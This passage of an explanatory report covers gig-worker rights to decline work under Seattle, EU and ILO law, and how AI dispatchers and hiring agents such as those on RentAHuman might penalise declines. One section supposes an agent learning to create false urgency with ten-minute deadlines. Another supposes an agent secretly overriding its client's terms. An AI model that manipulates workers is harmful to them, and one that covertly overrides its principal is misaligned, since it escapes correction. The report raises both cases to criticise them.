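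The ordinance would be much weaker if "adverse action" meant only closing an account. The flexibility section of the city's guidance gives no example involving ranking or priority, so it doesn't settle whether a company may move couriers down the queue for declining offers. The better reading is that this is prohibited, because the guidance describes a right not to be "penalized" for refusing offers. Losing work to others in the queue is an obvious penalty, even if the company calls it a reward for couriers who accept more.

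A learned model that sends fewer offers to people who seem likely to refuse them would be harder to challenge, because the company could call this a prediction about the next offer, not a response to earlier refusals.

Workers may also cancel a job after accepting it if they have cause. The ordinance recognises four causes:

- the offer was substantially inaccurate
- the worker needs the customer to be present or to reply, and the customer isn't or doesn't
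- an unforeseen obstacle makes it impracticable to finish on time
- the worker makes a good-faith complaint of harassment or discrimination

In one of Seattle's examples, a customer wants a 10-foot package delivered but enters its length as 1 foot. By the time the customer corrects the mistake, the driver has spent 30 minutes on the job and driven 10 miles. The driver can cancel, and the company must pay for the time and distance. The payment comes to $22.10 at the 2026 rates of $0.47 a minute and $0.80 a mile listed in the Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Worker Minimum Payment Ordinance*.

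This is fairer than a completion rate that counts every abandoned job the same way. But an obstacle must be outside the worker's control, so a courier could probably cancel because of sudden illness but probably not because of tiredness alone.

The ordinance leaves out a lot of gig work. It exempts ride-hailing and taxis, so it protects an Uber courier who refuses a meal delivery but not an Uber driver who refuses a passenger. It also exempts services provided entirely online, which includes most work on Upwork and Mechanical Turk. Another exemption covers some marketplaces where workers set their own rates and mostly arrange jobs at least two hours ahead.

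Seattle's right to decline and its minimum pay rates took effect on the same day, which makes the city a poor place to measure what a right to decline does to earnings and waiting times. If companies passed the cost of the pay rates on to customers, customers might order less and couriers might wait longer, even if nobody declined more often. The city publishes research based on companies' records, but a change in average earnings or waits wouldn't show which part of the ordinance caused it.

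### Seattle's limits on deactivation

Seattle has enforced a second law, the App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance, since January 2025. Uber's *Seattle deactivations policy* says the company can no longer deactivate a courier for reasons including their hours or availability, cancelling with cause, and refusing "any number or proportion of offers". The last phrase closes the loophole in California's wording. A company also can't deactivate anyone solely because of a quantitative metric, so DoorDash couldn't rely on its 90% completion rate alone.

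According to a fact sheet from the Seattle Office of Labor Standards, companies must investigate first and give 14 days' notice, except in cases of egregious misconduct. Workers can see the records the company used and can appeal.

Uber and Instacart, a grocery delivery company, sued to overturn the law. In March 2026 a federal appeals court refused to block it while the case continues, according to the Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance Stands Against a Challenge* (2026). The judges found that the law regulates conduct, not protected speech, and that it isn't unconstitutionally vague. By then 249 workers had asked the city about the law, and city staff had helped more than 30 get their accounts back.

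The ordinance counts a temporary block as a deactivation, so it would also cover time-outs like those Uber once used. It doesn't help a courier whose account works normally but rarely receives offers.

### What the EU requires of automated systems

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, formally *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), regulates platforms' software but, unlike Seattle's law, gives workers no right to decline work. Article 2 covers any system that takes or supports decisions about access to assignments, earnings or working time, which clearly includes an AI dispatcher. The directive's rules on personal data and automated decisions protect self-employed couriers as well as employees.

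Article 9 is the most useful for people who decline often. Platforms must tell workers which main parameters a system uses, their relative importance, and how workers' own behaviour influences decisions. They must provide this information by the first working day, before any change that affects working conditions, and whenever a worker asks. A company that gives couriers lower priority for declining work would therefore have to tell them. But it might be able to comply with a rough ranking of the parameters, which would not show couriers how much longer they will wait after ten refusals.

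Article 11 entitles workers to an explanation of any decision that an automated system takes or supports. They must get written reasons for the most serious decisions, such as suspending an account or refusing payment. Workers can also contest decisions that affect their working conditions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). These rights are hard to use against an unannounced fall in offers, because couriers aren't told when a nearby order goes to someone else and so can't ask about that decision.

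Under Article 10, a human must make any decision to suspend or close an account, or any other decision "of equivalent detriment". A courier who loses nine-tenths of their offers could argue that this is as bad as a suspension, but one who loses a fifth probably couldn't. Platforms must also evaluate the effects of automated decisions at least every two years, with workers' representatives involved, and give the people overseeing the system the authority to override it.

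Article 7 bars platforms from using personal data to predict whether someone will exercise a fundamental right, such as collective action, or to infer their health or union membership. A dispatcher therefore couldn't lawfully score couriers on how likely they are to join a strike. It could still predict whether they will accept a particular offer, though during a campaign like #DeclineNow the two predictions might be almost the same. The Bologna court wanted sick riders to be excused, but under Article 7 a platform can't guess from their data who was ill, so riders would have to give the reason themselves.

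The rule closest to a right to work at one's own pace is in the Directive's safety provisions, which bar automated systems from putting undue pressure on workers, according to Mondaq's *New EU Directive Impacting Digital Platforms and Individuals Working for Them*. A countdown that gives a cyclist a few seconds to answer in traffic and a tier that a courier can lose by resting both seem like good examples of such pressure, but courts will have to decide much of what "undue" means. Self-employed couriers may not be able to rely on this rule, because the Directive reserves the term "platform worker" for people who have an employment relationship or whom the law presumes to have one.

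Article 5 presumes that a worker is an employee if the facts indicate direction and control, and the platform must prove otherwise. This may discourage platforms from penalizing workers who decline jobs, because such penalties look a lot like control. A company that wants to keep its couriers self-employed therefore has a reason to let them decline freely, while one that accepts being their employer could schedule their shifts instead.

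### Only four countries met the deadline

EU governments had until 2 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law. All but four missed the deadline, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026, EUobserver). Writing on the Hungarian news site 444 and citing EUobserver, Haász (2026) lists the four as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) had reported in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that only Estonia, Italy and Slovakia had written it into law.

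Haász reports that two other countries, Malta and Cyprus, already have laws giving platform workers employment status, and that Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia have adopted parts of the Directive. A directive is an instruction to governments, so a courier in a country that hasn't written it into national law generally can't sue a private company for breaking it.

### A worldwide treaty on platform work

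On 12 June 2026 the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for labour standards, adopted the first global treaty on platform work, the *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (No. 193). It covers workers whether or not they are employees, though governments may exclude limited categories. The treaty binds only countries that ratify it and takes effect a year after the second ratification, so it can't be in force anywhere before June 2027.

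Article 5 protects workers who leave a situation that they reasonably believe presents "an imminent and serious danger" to their life or health. They must tell the platform without delay, and they must not suffer "undue consequences" for leaving. This protection is stronger than a ban on deactivation alone, since a lower acceptance rate or a lost bonus could also be an undue consequence. But the article refers to removing oneself from a situation, which fits a courier who abandons a delivery on an icy road better than one who declines it beforehand. It also doesn't protect someone who turns down work because the pay is low or to put a child to bed.

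The Convention's rules on automated systems are looser than the EU's. Article 13 requires platforms to tell workers how far such systems affect their access to work, but not how much weight each factor has. Under Article 15, workers can ask for a written explanation of significant decisions that harm their access to work. They can also ask for a review involving a human if the platform withholds pay or closes their account. A worker who gets fewer offers may therefore be entitled to an explanation but not to a review. Article 17 prohibits deactivation only when the grounds are discriminatory or otherwise unlawful, so a country that lets companies remove workers for declining offers could ratify the Convention without changing that.

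### Keeping the account but losing the offers

The laws differ most in how they treat a company that leaves a courier's account open but sends it less work.

| Law | Closing an account because of declines | Sending fewer offers because of declines |
|---|---|---|
| Seattle's pay ordinance | Forbidden | Probably forbidden, but the city's guidance gives no example |
| Seattle's deactivation ordinance | Forbidden, whatever the number of declines | Not covered |
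| EU Directive | Allowed unless national law forbids it, but a human must decide and give reasons | Allowed unless it puts undue pressure on workers, but the platform must disclose how declines affect offers |
| Convention No. 193 | Allowed unless national law forbids it | Allowed, but workers can ask for an explanation if the effect is significant |

Couriers who are quietly sent fewer offers can lose a lot of income, even where the law guarantees minimum pay. At Seattle's 2026 rates, a delivery that lasts 20 minutes and covers three miles pays at least $11.80. With ten-minute waits between such deliveries, a courier completes two an hour and earns $23.60. If the waits double, the courier completes 1.5 an hour and earns $17.70, a loss of 25%. Every delivery still pays the legal minimum, because paid time starts only when the courier accepts an offer.

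Seattle's routine data wouldn't reveal this. Under the city's *Final Rules*, companies report quarterly on the number of offers, completed jobs and cancellations, and on the spread of couriers' available time. The reports don't link a courier's refusals to the offers that courier gets later. The city has the legal power to order companies to supply more precise samples.

### When an AI agent does the hiring

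All these laws place duties on the company or person behind the software, so they would cover an AI agent's operator only if the operator met the legal definition of a platform. Seattle's pay ordinance applies only to companies that average at least 250 workers a week worldwide. An agent that hired 30 new people every week would hire 1,560 people a year, but its operator would still be far below that threshold. If the agent hired couriers through an existing delivery app, the app's owner would still have to obey the ordinance.

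The Directive's definition of a platform has no minimum size, but organising paid work must be a "necessary and essential component" of a service that someone has requested. An AI service that sends people on errands for its customers would probably qualify, while a general-purpose assistant that occasionally hires a plumber probably wouldn't. A company whose agent hires people for its own needs is harder to classify. Convention No. 193 lacks the "necessary and essential" test and covers anyone who "facilitates" such work using automated decisions, so it may reach more of these agents once countries ratify it.

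Where the Directive applies, it would restrict an agent that chats with workers more than it restricts DeepRed. Article 7 forbids processing personal data on a worker's emotional or psychological state, so the agent couldn't lawfully detect that someone felt guilty about declining and use that guilt to press them into a shift.

Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?* argues that the Convention's rights to explanation and review could be a model for protecting workers outside platforms, since an automated system can threaten someone's livelihood in any workplace. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation applies outside platforms, but its Article 22 focuses on decisions based solely on automated processing. An employer could try to avoid that article by having a manager approve the software's recommendations. The operator of an agent that hired and rejected people entirely on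 its own would not have that defence.

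## AI agents that assign tasks to people

The AI dispatchers at big delivery and ride-hailing companies, such as DoorDash's DeepRed, send people offers but don't talk with them. A language-model agent can do much more of a manager's job, because it can advertise work, discuss it, choose a person and judge the result. These agents are new, and there is little evidence about them.

Some AI agents that assign tasks are meant for use inside organisations. According to Maritan, StaffPro, the staffing agent described earlier, is designed to learn which teammates each worker prefers. The same approach might suit field service, where a company sends engineers to repair boilers or lifts, though StaffPro's simulated office did not include traffic or missed appointments.

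Other agents hire strangers, and the best-documented place where they do so is a website called RentAHuman.

### How an agent hires someone on RentAHuman

RentAHuman opened in February 2026 as a marketplace where AI agents could pay people for tasks software can't do, such as inspecting a shop or collecting a package. In Y Combinator's *RentAHuman*, co-founder Alexander Liteplo says the aim is to let agents "allocate and orchestrate global labor". The company's home page, *Hire humans for any task*, lists four steps: prompt, match, proof and payment.

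Pkg Stats' *rentahuman-mcp* reproduces the company's instructions to agents. In one example, an agent offers $35 for an hour's work picking up a package from a post office. The agent can post the job publicly, or search for people by skill and hourly rate and write to them directly. The site can alert the agent as soon as anyone applies. The agent reads the applications and accepts one. Once every place on a job is filled, the site automatically rejects the remaining applicants.

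The worker then does the job and sends evidence, typically a photo, according to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*. Meanwhile, the site holds the money in escrow until the agent or its operator approves the work. An agent that isn't satisfied can open a dispute, which freezes the payment until an administrator reviews it. If the agent does nothing, the money can still go to the worker. In another example, payment for a job due on 1 April is released on 3 April. This sensibly protects the worker if an agent loses track of a job.

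People are still involved on the hiring side. An agent can register without a human, but for direct hires most accounts get a link to a checkout page, where someone has to pay before the work begins. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) points out that no legal system recognises an agent as a person, so a person is also needed for legal purposes.

One widely reported job shows how unclear responsibility can become. In March 2026 a bot called Klawfman used the site to have a lobster released into the sea, and the content creator Karim Alejandro Vazquez Alvarez filmed it on the ocean floor. The bot wrote that it had released his $270, but Alvarez complained that he had worked for two days without being paid. According to Futurism's *Liberation Day*, the bot's handlers said they had sent the money and suggested that the site was at fault. *Liberation Day* also reports that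 the process wasn't strictly automated.

### Many profiles and few jobs

RentAHuman has far more people looking for work than jobs to give them. For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) downloaded every publicly visible listing on 20 February 2026 and found 303. The site reported 539,000 registered workers at the time, or nearly 1,800 for each listing.

That ratio overstates the shortage, since some listings had places for hundreds of people. The 303 listings offered 12,049 places in total, or one for every 45 registered workers. The listings had drawn 50,953 applications. The typical listing had 29, and one had 7,815.

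The number of profiles hardly grew between July, when JURIST reported more than 776,000, and early December, when the home page showed "787k+". Many people may have signed up out of curiosity, as JURIST's writer did.

It is also hard to tell how many of the jobs come from agents. Mehta and Deshkumar found that 99 of the 303 listings (32.7%) came through the site's connections for software. A person can use those connections too, and an agent can post through an ordinary browser, so the true share from agents could be lower or higher. Workers had almost no way to tell whether an agent had posted a job, because the site's data labelled 300 of the 303 posters "human", including all 99 that had used the software connections.

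Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, reviewed research on AI agents up to the end of August 2026. They found stronger evidence that agents can take more kinds of action than evidence that they finish jobs reliably or that anyone can check their work independently. Similarly, RentAHuman shows that an agent can hire a person, but not that this happens often.

### How much proof the listings demand

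*Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examines what workers on RentAHuman must do to show that they have finished a job. The study collected 981 listings on 31 May 2026, 980 from RentAHuman and one from a second marketplace. A third marketplace had no jobs. Removing advertisements and similar posts left 779 listings. Two people coded each listing separately, and a third settled their disagreements.

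| What the listing asked for | Share of 779 listings |
|---|---|
| Written confirmation | 57.8% |
| Action in the physical world | 48.5% |
| Photo | 37.1% |
| Proof of identity | 30.9% |
| Video | 26.6% |
| Use of the worker's own online account | 24.4% |
| Work, availability or evidence on separate occasions | 19.4% |
| Proof of location | 10.7% |

YeckehZaare also scored each listing from 0 to 5 for how much it demanded, and 56.2% scored 4 or 5. The researcher devised the scale without input from workers. The individual requirements are more useful than the score, especially *recurring monitoring*, YeckehZaare's term for a demand for work, availability or evidence on separate occasions. Of the requirements in the study, this comes closest to a demand that people stay available after doing the job, but it is also the one the two coders agreed on least.

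The listings don't show that agents demand more availability than human clients do. Recurring monitoring appeared in 38.9% of the 72 listings labelled as coming from an agent or bot, compared with 17.3% of the 676 labelled human, but a single display name accounts for 25 of the 28 agent listings that included it. Without that name, the rates are 8.3% for agents and 16.6% for humans. The labels are also a weak guide to who was behind a job, since users or the site supply them, and the same display name appears on listings labelled human too.

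Listings also show only what posters asked for. More than half of the 779 had already been cancelled when YeckehZaare collected them, and the study doesn't record who did the work, how long it took or whether they got paid.

### What workers expect from an AI manager

Research on AI managers has so far relied more on what people say and imagine than on trials. *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025), presented at a 2026 conference, examines *manager clone agents*, which learn from a manager's messages and decisions and stand in for that manager. Thirteen managers and ten workers took part in six two-hour workshops. They recalled times when a manager's presence or absence had mattered, wrote short stories in which a clone took the manager's place, and acted out their reactions to each other's stories.

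Both groups liked the idea of a manager who was always reachable. One worker imagined a clone that would give him a ranked list of tasks on Monday. If it couldn't answer a question, it would contact the real manager and suggest something useful to do in the meantime. That would be convenient, but it would also fill the gaps in which people now rest. The same worker liked the idea of playing back a clone's messages whenever it suited him, which would give him more control over his pace.

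Other participants expected pressure. A company vice-president said workers might feel they had two bosses, one of whom "keeps asking endless questions". Several workers said they would feel unimportant if their manager sent a clone to a one-to-one meeting. Participants suggested a protected right to ask for a human instead.

Most of the participants had never used the technology in their stories. All but two were 33 or younger, and most came from office teams in fields such as design, technology and media. A courier would probably worry about different things, starting with pay.

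For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee (2026) interviewed 16 people in healthcare, finance and management about AI systems they already worked with. Some of these systems acted as managers and directed people's work. Lee found that they displaced the social arrangements through which people had negotiated and learned their jobs, and that workers could be held responsible for outcomes the AI now decided. The first finding matters for workers' ability to choose their own pace, because much of the slack in an ordinary job comes from asking a colleague for an extra day.

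Neither study can show whether an AI manager makes people work longer or answer faster. That would take a trial comparing teams with and without one.

### Three ways to reward availability by accident

The rewards described in earlier sections mostly exist because a company decided to offer them. An agent could end up favouring people who are always available even if the company never decided to reward availability. None of the studies above found an agent doing this. There is indirect evidence for the first of the three ways it could happen described below, and the other two are inferences from how these systems work.

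An agent may keep *re-hiring whoever answered first*. When one errand draws 29 applications, the easiest method is to take the first suitable person. Suppose two equally good workers want the same jobs, but one checks the site every ten minutes and the other every four hours. If jobs appear at random times, the second worker will see a job first about once in 48 times. If the agent then prefers people it has hired before, the first worker will keep this advantage on later jobs, including those with a week's notice, where a fast reply has no value.

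In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026), a language model scoring freelancers preferred people with a record, marking down most heavily those with too little work experience and those with no previous activity on the platform. Nobody in that study was hired for answering first, so the idea that AI agents favor people who answer first remains a guess, though a likely one on a site that alerts agents to each application as it arrives.

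*A model that predicts who will accept an offer* can have a similar effect. Delivery and ride-hailing companies already use such models, but the claim that workers lose offers because of them is an inference. Even a small difference in predicted acceptance could matter. Suppose the model gives one courier an 82% chance of accepting and an otherwise identical courier 80%. A dispatcher that always picks the higher score will send the first courier every offer that comes up while both are free.

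A courier who is predicted to refuse work receives fewer offers, and so has few chances to prove the prediction wrong. A parent who turned down evening work during the school holidays might want it in September, but the model can't learn this if it has stopped sending evening offers. Predicting acceptance can help workers, for example when a model learns that someone dislikes long pick-ups and sends them short ones. It becomes harmful when the model treats refusal as a fixed trait of the person.

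The last route is that *urgent messages bring faster replies*. Suppose an agent's operator judges it by how quickly it fills jobs. The agent asks some people "Are you free on Thursday?" and tells others that it needs an answer within ten minutes. If the second message works better, the agent will learn to use it more, either through training or through notes it keeps on past jobs. Soon it will set ten-minute deadlines even for jobs that are days away. People who can't answer in time lose the work, and the rest learn to keep their phones within reach. The agent's results look excellent because they don't measure how often it interrupts people's personal time.

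This route is purely inferred, but it is the most worrying of the three because it needs no record of any worker. Even if an engineer deleted every acceptance rate and reply time from the system, the agent would still have learned how to hurry people.

### How an agent differs from a gig app

A courier can escape a delivery app's software by logging off, but an AI agent that writes to people can reach them when they aren't working. RentAHuman emails workers when an agent messages them, and tells agents in its instructions that this makes people more likely to respond promptly even if they aren't checking the site. The company limits these emails to one every four hours per person and lets people opt out. The limit protects people's rest, but it also gives an advantage to anyone who watches the site all day, since a worker who relies on email may not hear about a second message for hours.

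An AI agent that works around the clock has less need for a quick answer than a human manager does. It can read a reply at 3 am as easily as at noon, and waiting won't annoy it. If it pushes people to reply quickly, the pressure comes from its client or from how its operator measures its performance.

An agent can also work for many clients at once. A courier with a poor acceptance rate on DoorDash can start over on Uber, but an agent that hired for fifty businesses could penalize a worker at all of them for one late reply.

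Workers could also hear from many agents at once. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) studies a related problem, in which several agents working for one person all need that person's input, such as two coding agents that have both stopped to wait for answers. The best choice for each agent depends on how busy the person is and what the other agents need. Agents that belong to the same person could be designed to take turns, but agents hiring for rival clients would usually not know about each other, so a worker could get too many messages even if each agent sent a reasonable number.

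The most hopeful difference is that an agent can ask people what they want, though it may not act on the answer. *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work* (Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing whether it would. In the study, 800 people and 21 language models each played a manager who assigned tasks either to a human worker or to an AI system. The manager knew how accurate each would be and how much the human would enjoy the task compared with the work they would otherwise do.

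In the first experiment, with 200 people, Collins and colleagues estimated an *exchange rate*, the number of points of enjoyment needed to make up for one point of accuracy. For people it was about 3.5, so if the AI system was ten points more accurate, the human's enjoyment had to be about 35 points higher before people would typically give the human the task. People cared more about sparing someone an unpleasant task than about giving them a pleasant one. Most of the models also gave enjoyment some weight, but 13 of the 21 differed significantly from people, and eight of those gave it less weight.

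The other 600 people also knew how important each task was. Their exchange rate rose from 2.96 for low stakes to 4.03 for medium and 6.11 for high. The models' rates varied far more, with a median gap of 18.1 between low and high stakes, compared with 3.2 for people. At low stakes, 17 of the 21 models gave enjoyment more weight than people did. At high stakes, 19 gave it less, and in five it never outweighed accuracy.

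This means an operator could make many models stop considering workers' preferences just by describing every job as important, and businesses tend to think their jobs are important. But the study was about enjoyment, and a model might treat a request for slower work or free evenings differently.

The imaginary worker also always had something else to do, so losing a task did them no harm. A freelancer who tells an agent that they dislike evening work may get less work.

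## Should an AI dispatcher put chosen pace ahead of throughput?

An AI dispatcher can ask people how much they want to work, but it still needs a rule for cases where following their answers would slow everything down. Putting chosen pace ahead of throughput means accepting some slower or lost jobs so that workers don't lose offers, pay or standing because of when they work, what they decline or how fast they reply. Workers can still get different numbers of jobs. A courier who works ten hours a week will get about a fifth as many offers as one who works fifty, and has no grounds for complaint unless there is also a flexibility penalty.

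People could reasonably defend four different rules.

### Serve throughput

The simplest rule is to complete as many jobs as possible. Each completed job serves a customer and pays a worker, and anyone who wants more work can get it by accepting more. A restaurant manager with a Saturday shift to fill calls the waiter who usually says yes, and few people would think this unfair to the waiter who usually says no. Workers might choose this rule themselves, since drivers in the Singapore taxi simulation earned more once none of them could be choosy.

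A count of completed jobs leaves out what the worker gives up to do each one. Suppose a delivery pays $8, and the customer and the company together gain $4 from it after paying the courier. The courier wants to go home and wouldn't normally take the job for less than $15. If they accept, they lose $7 and everyone else gains $4, for a net loss of $3. Now suppose the courier would lose a rewards tier worth $10 by declining. They accept because losing $7 is better than losing $10, and the dispatcher counts the job as a success despite the net loss.

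Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026), in *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, found a similar problem at a group of hospitals. AI made radiotherapy planning about 15% faster, but within months clinicians feared that their own judgement was fading, and the usual performance measures didn't pick this up.

In defense of throughput, the same penalty sometimes gets the right result. If the customer and the company gained $10 from the delivery instead of $4, it would be worth doing, and a courier who thought only of their own afternoon would wrongly decline it. But a dispatcher that only counts jobs can't distinguish the two deliveries, and a company that could distinguish them could offer the courier more money for the more valuable one.

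### Never count a decline against anyone

Under the second rule, declining an offer never affects later offers. Freedom to decline is worth little if a worker who uses it loses jobs the next week. A company that signs people up as independent contractors and tells them they may decline anything has little reason to complain when they do. Workers can also trust this rule more easily than one that counts declines a little, because if they can't tell how much a decline counts, they will accept bad jobs to be safe.

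This rule can look foolish in practice. A courier who always declines long pick-ups would go on receiving them, and another could leave the app open during a nap while every offer expires. The delay is usually small, though. Suppose ten couriers are idle and three of them are asleep. The dispatcher picks at random, doesn't try the same person twice, and can count on anyone awake to accept. Then

average wasted offers = sleeping couriers ÷ (awake couriers + 1) = 3 ÷ 8 = 0.375

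At 50 seconds each, that comes to about 19 seconds per order. The delay is longer if the dispatcher always starts with the nearest courier and that courier is asleep, since every order is then delayed by the full 50 seconds.

A sensible version of the rule can deal with both couriers. The dispatcher may use declines to learn which jobs a person wants, as long as it doesn't send them fewer of the jobs they want. It may also pause someone who lets three offers in a row expire, then restore them to the same position when they tap the screen. But some couriers will decline most offers with no pattern, and under the rule the dispatcher can only keep sending them offers and accept the delays, which customers will notice if there are enough of these couriers.

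### Pay openly for availability

Waiting to be called is a service, and other employers pay for it. Firefighters, for example, earn wages on nights without a fire. A delivery company could likewise pay couriers who promise to take any order within three kilometres between 6 and 9 pm. Couriers who accepted would give up some of their chosen pace for a stated payment, and the rest would keep theirs. Strictly speaking, this would create no flexibility penalty, because the on-call couriers would earn more for the added service of being available, not for the same work.

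But the company has to fund these payments. Suppose 40 couriers sign up at $6 an hour for three hours, which costs $720, and the evening brings 1,000 orders that pay $8 each. The company could recover the whole cost by cutting pay by 72 cents an order, but couriers who didn't sign up would then take a 9% pay cut. The company will also want to use the couriers it is already paying, and if it sends them orders first, it has recreated the priority queue.

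The company could avoid the second problem by having the dispatcher call on the on-call promise only after two people had declined an order. Until then, everyone, including the on-call couriers, would get ordinary offers on the same terms. This would delay an order by at most 100 seconds. The pay cut is harder to prevent. A company can commit to keeping its rate per order when the on-call payments begin, but after a few years nobody will know what rate it would have paid without those payments.

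### Limit hours, even against a person's wishes

Drivers shouldn't be free to choose a pace that endangers other people. A driver in the thirteenth hour of a shift can endanger a cyclist who never agreed to that schedule. A limit on hours would help protect the cyclist, and it would also keep drivers from having to match each other's ever longer hours when long hours earn priority.

However, such a limit cuts income most for the people who most need the money, and it may not make anyone safer. If one app logs a driver off after ten hours, the driver can open another, and neither company knows the total hours worked. Hours online are also a poor measure of tiredness, because someone in the second hour of driving may have come straight from a night shift in a warehouse. The evidence that availability rewards cause fatigue is also still weak.

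Companies could pool their records of hours, though this would reduce privacy somewhat. A gentler option is to limit the reward instead of the hours. If time beyond eight hours a day never counted towards a tier, bonus or score, the company would stop encouraging exhaustion but still let drivers decide how long to work. A hard limit at some higher number of hours still seems right for drivers, but it makes no sense for someone labelling images at home, whose tiredness endangers nobody else.

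### Is a pace chosen under financial need really chosen?

A courier who works sixty hours a week to pay the rent may not feel that they chose those hours. If so, the "chosen pace" that a dispatcher respects is really set by the rent. The freedom to decline work also seems to help people with savings most, since they can wait for a better offer.

But nearly everyone works because they need money. A dispatcher that overrode poor people's decisions on the grounds that poverty had forced them would leave them poorer and treat them as less able than everyone else to run their own lives. People without savings also lose the most from a penalty for declining work, because they can least afford a slow week.

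A more useful distinction is between a courier's existing need for money and the pressure the dispatcher adds. Suppose a courier needs $600 a week, which takes 30 hours at $20 an hour. If a priority rule sends part-timers fewer offers and their earnings fall to $17 an hour, it takes just over 35. The courier chose to work the five extra hours, but only because of the rule. So it makes sense to ask whether people would keep the same pace without the reward if their hourly earnings stayed the same.

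A company could pass this test and still treat people badly, because respect for chosen pace can't make up for low pay. If it paid everyone $10 an hour with no rewards or penalties, the same courier would have to work sixty hours.

### May an agent weigh workers' interests against its client's instructions?

An agent that dispatches people usually works for someone else, such as a delivery company. The AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI publish documents on how they want their language models to behave, including towards people who aren't giving the instructions. These documents apply to agents that run on the companies' models, but not to an optimiser like DeepRed.

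*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which guides the training of Anthropic's Claude models, distinguishes between people whose instructions count and people whose interests count. Claude can take instructions from both *operators*, the businesses that deploy it, and *users*, the people who talk to it in those deployments. It should still care about the well-being of others. In a negotiation, for example, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing their interests.

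A courier's position therefore depends on how the company sets up the agent. A courier who chats with a Claude-based dispatcher inside a delivery app seems to be a user. The operator may restrict what Claude does for users but may not turn it against their basic interests, and Claude should not manipulate them, for instance by creating false urgency. A worker on RentAHuman who hears from a client's agent is more like the other party in a negotiation. Claude is supposed to avoid deceiving anyone it deals with, so it shouldn't tell either worker that a job needs an answer within ten minutes when it doesn't.

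Askell and colleagues want Claude to follow unexplained instructions if a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason for them. Faster lunches are a plausible reason. If an operator's goals conflict with a user's, Claude should lean towards the operator, but not to the point of actively harming users or causing significant harm to third parties. Askell and colleagues compare Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but obeys the safety codes that protect others.

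They don't discuss whether losing offers counts as significant harm. A rule that cuts a courier's income by a quarter probably should count, and one that adds a minute's wait probably shouldn't. Claude is also meant to consider whether people consented and how vulnerable they are. These considerations conflict when a courier accepts harsh terms because the rent is due, since the courier has consented but is also vulnerable.

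The constitution also holds Claude to a higher standard for what it does on its own initiative than for what someone has told it to do. If Claude starts passing over people who decline work when the client never mentioned declines, that is harder to excuse than doing so on the client's orders.

OpenAI revised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* calls for models to use good judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation. Two of the new version's five core values are clearly relevant to couriers. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected.

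Neither value gives workers much protection against a client's explicit order. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new version with the old one and found the chain of command, which ranks whose instructions prevail, essentially unchanged. Developers still direct the model within OpenAI's limits. Users can now explicitly override the principle that a model should control its side effects, which nobody could override before. Those side effects might include a fall in some couriers' offers. When a model disagrees with someone, it should warn them but not substitute its own judgement.

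OpenAI explained in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal and that it doesn't want its models to pursue it autonomously. So if a client told a GPT-based dispatcher to favour couriers who never decline, the dispatcher would probably point out the effect on other couriers and then comply. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Model Spec's new examples have obvious answers. An example like this one would be more useful.

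Models don't always follow these documents. OpenAI admits that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as quoted in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) on the German site KIberblick. Anthropic gives a similar warning on its *Claude's Constitution* web page and adds that some specialised models don't fully fit the document.

Following a lawful instruction seems right here, even to someone who thinks the instruction is bad. An agent that secretly gave couriers better terms than its client had ordered would be making labour policy that nobody could see or correct. If the client has given no instruction, the agent still has to decide how to treat declines. Not counting them against couriers is the better default, since nobody has asked the agent to penalise declining, and the agent should tell the client that it is doing this.

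In *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that no formula can rank all the people a model affects indirectly. They suggest that designers consider who had little say in the design and who is most likely to be harmed. Couriers will often belong to both groups.

### Who pays for slower service?

If workers can decline jobs without penalty, either customers wait longer or pay more, or the company earns less. In the on-call example, the cost was 72 cents an order, which is small compared with the price of a meal, but it could well be higher elsewhere. Fares rose by nearly 8% in the simulation that removed Platform X's score.

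A small charge on every order is fairer than longer waits, because the waits fall mainly on people in places that couriers avoid. The company could also take the money from couriers' basic pay, but then couriers as a group would be paying for a freedom that the company claims to give them.

A company that is alone in putting chosen pace ahead of throughput may lose customers to a faster rival, but it may also attract workers, as Lyft's pay guarantee seems to have done. Which effect is larger probably depends on how scarce workers are. If couriers are hard to find, better terms bring more of them online and could even shorten waits. A company gains little from offering better terms when thousands of people are waiting to sign up, so chosen pace is least likely to survive competition where workers have the least power.

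In the previous Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) justified giving developers broad latitude partly by trusting that those who imposed overly restrictive rules on users would be less competitive. That may be right about users, who can switch to another app, but it doesn't work for people an agent hires. On RentAHuman, workers so outnumber jobs that a client loses almost nothing when one leaves.

This is a good argument for a law that binds every company. A model developer could also set a default for all its clients, though a client who disliked it could switch to another developer's model. The argument gives companies only a weak reason to do nothing in the meantime, because they are unlikely to lose many customers over a 19-second delay.

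### A lunch, a medicine run and a volunteer rota

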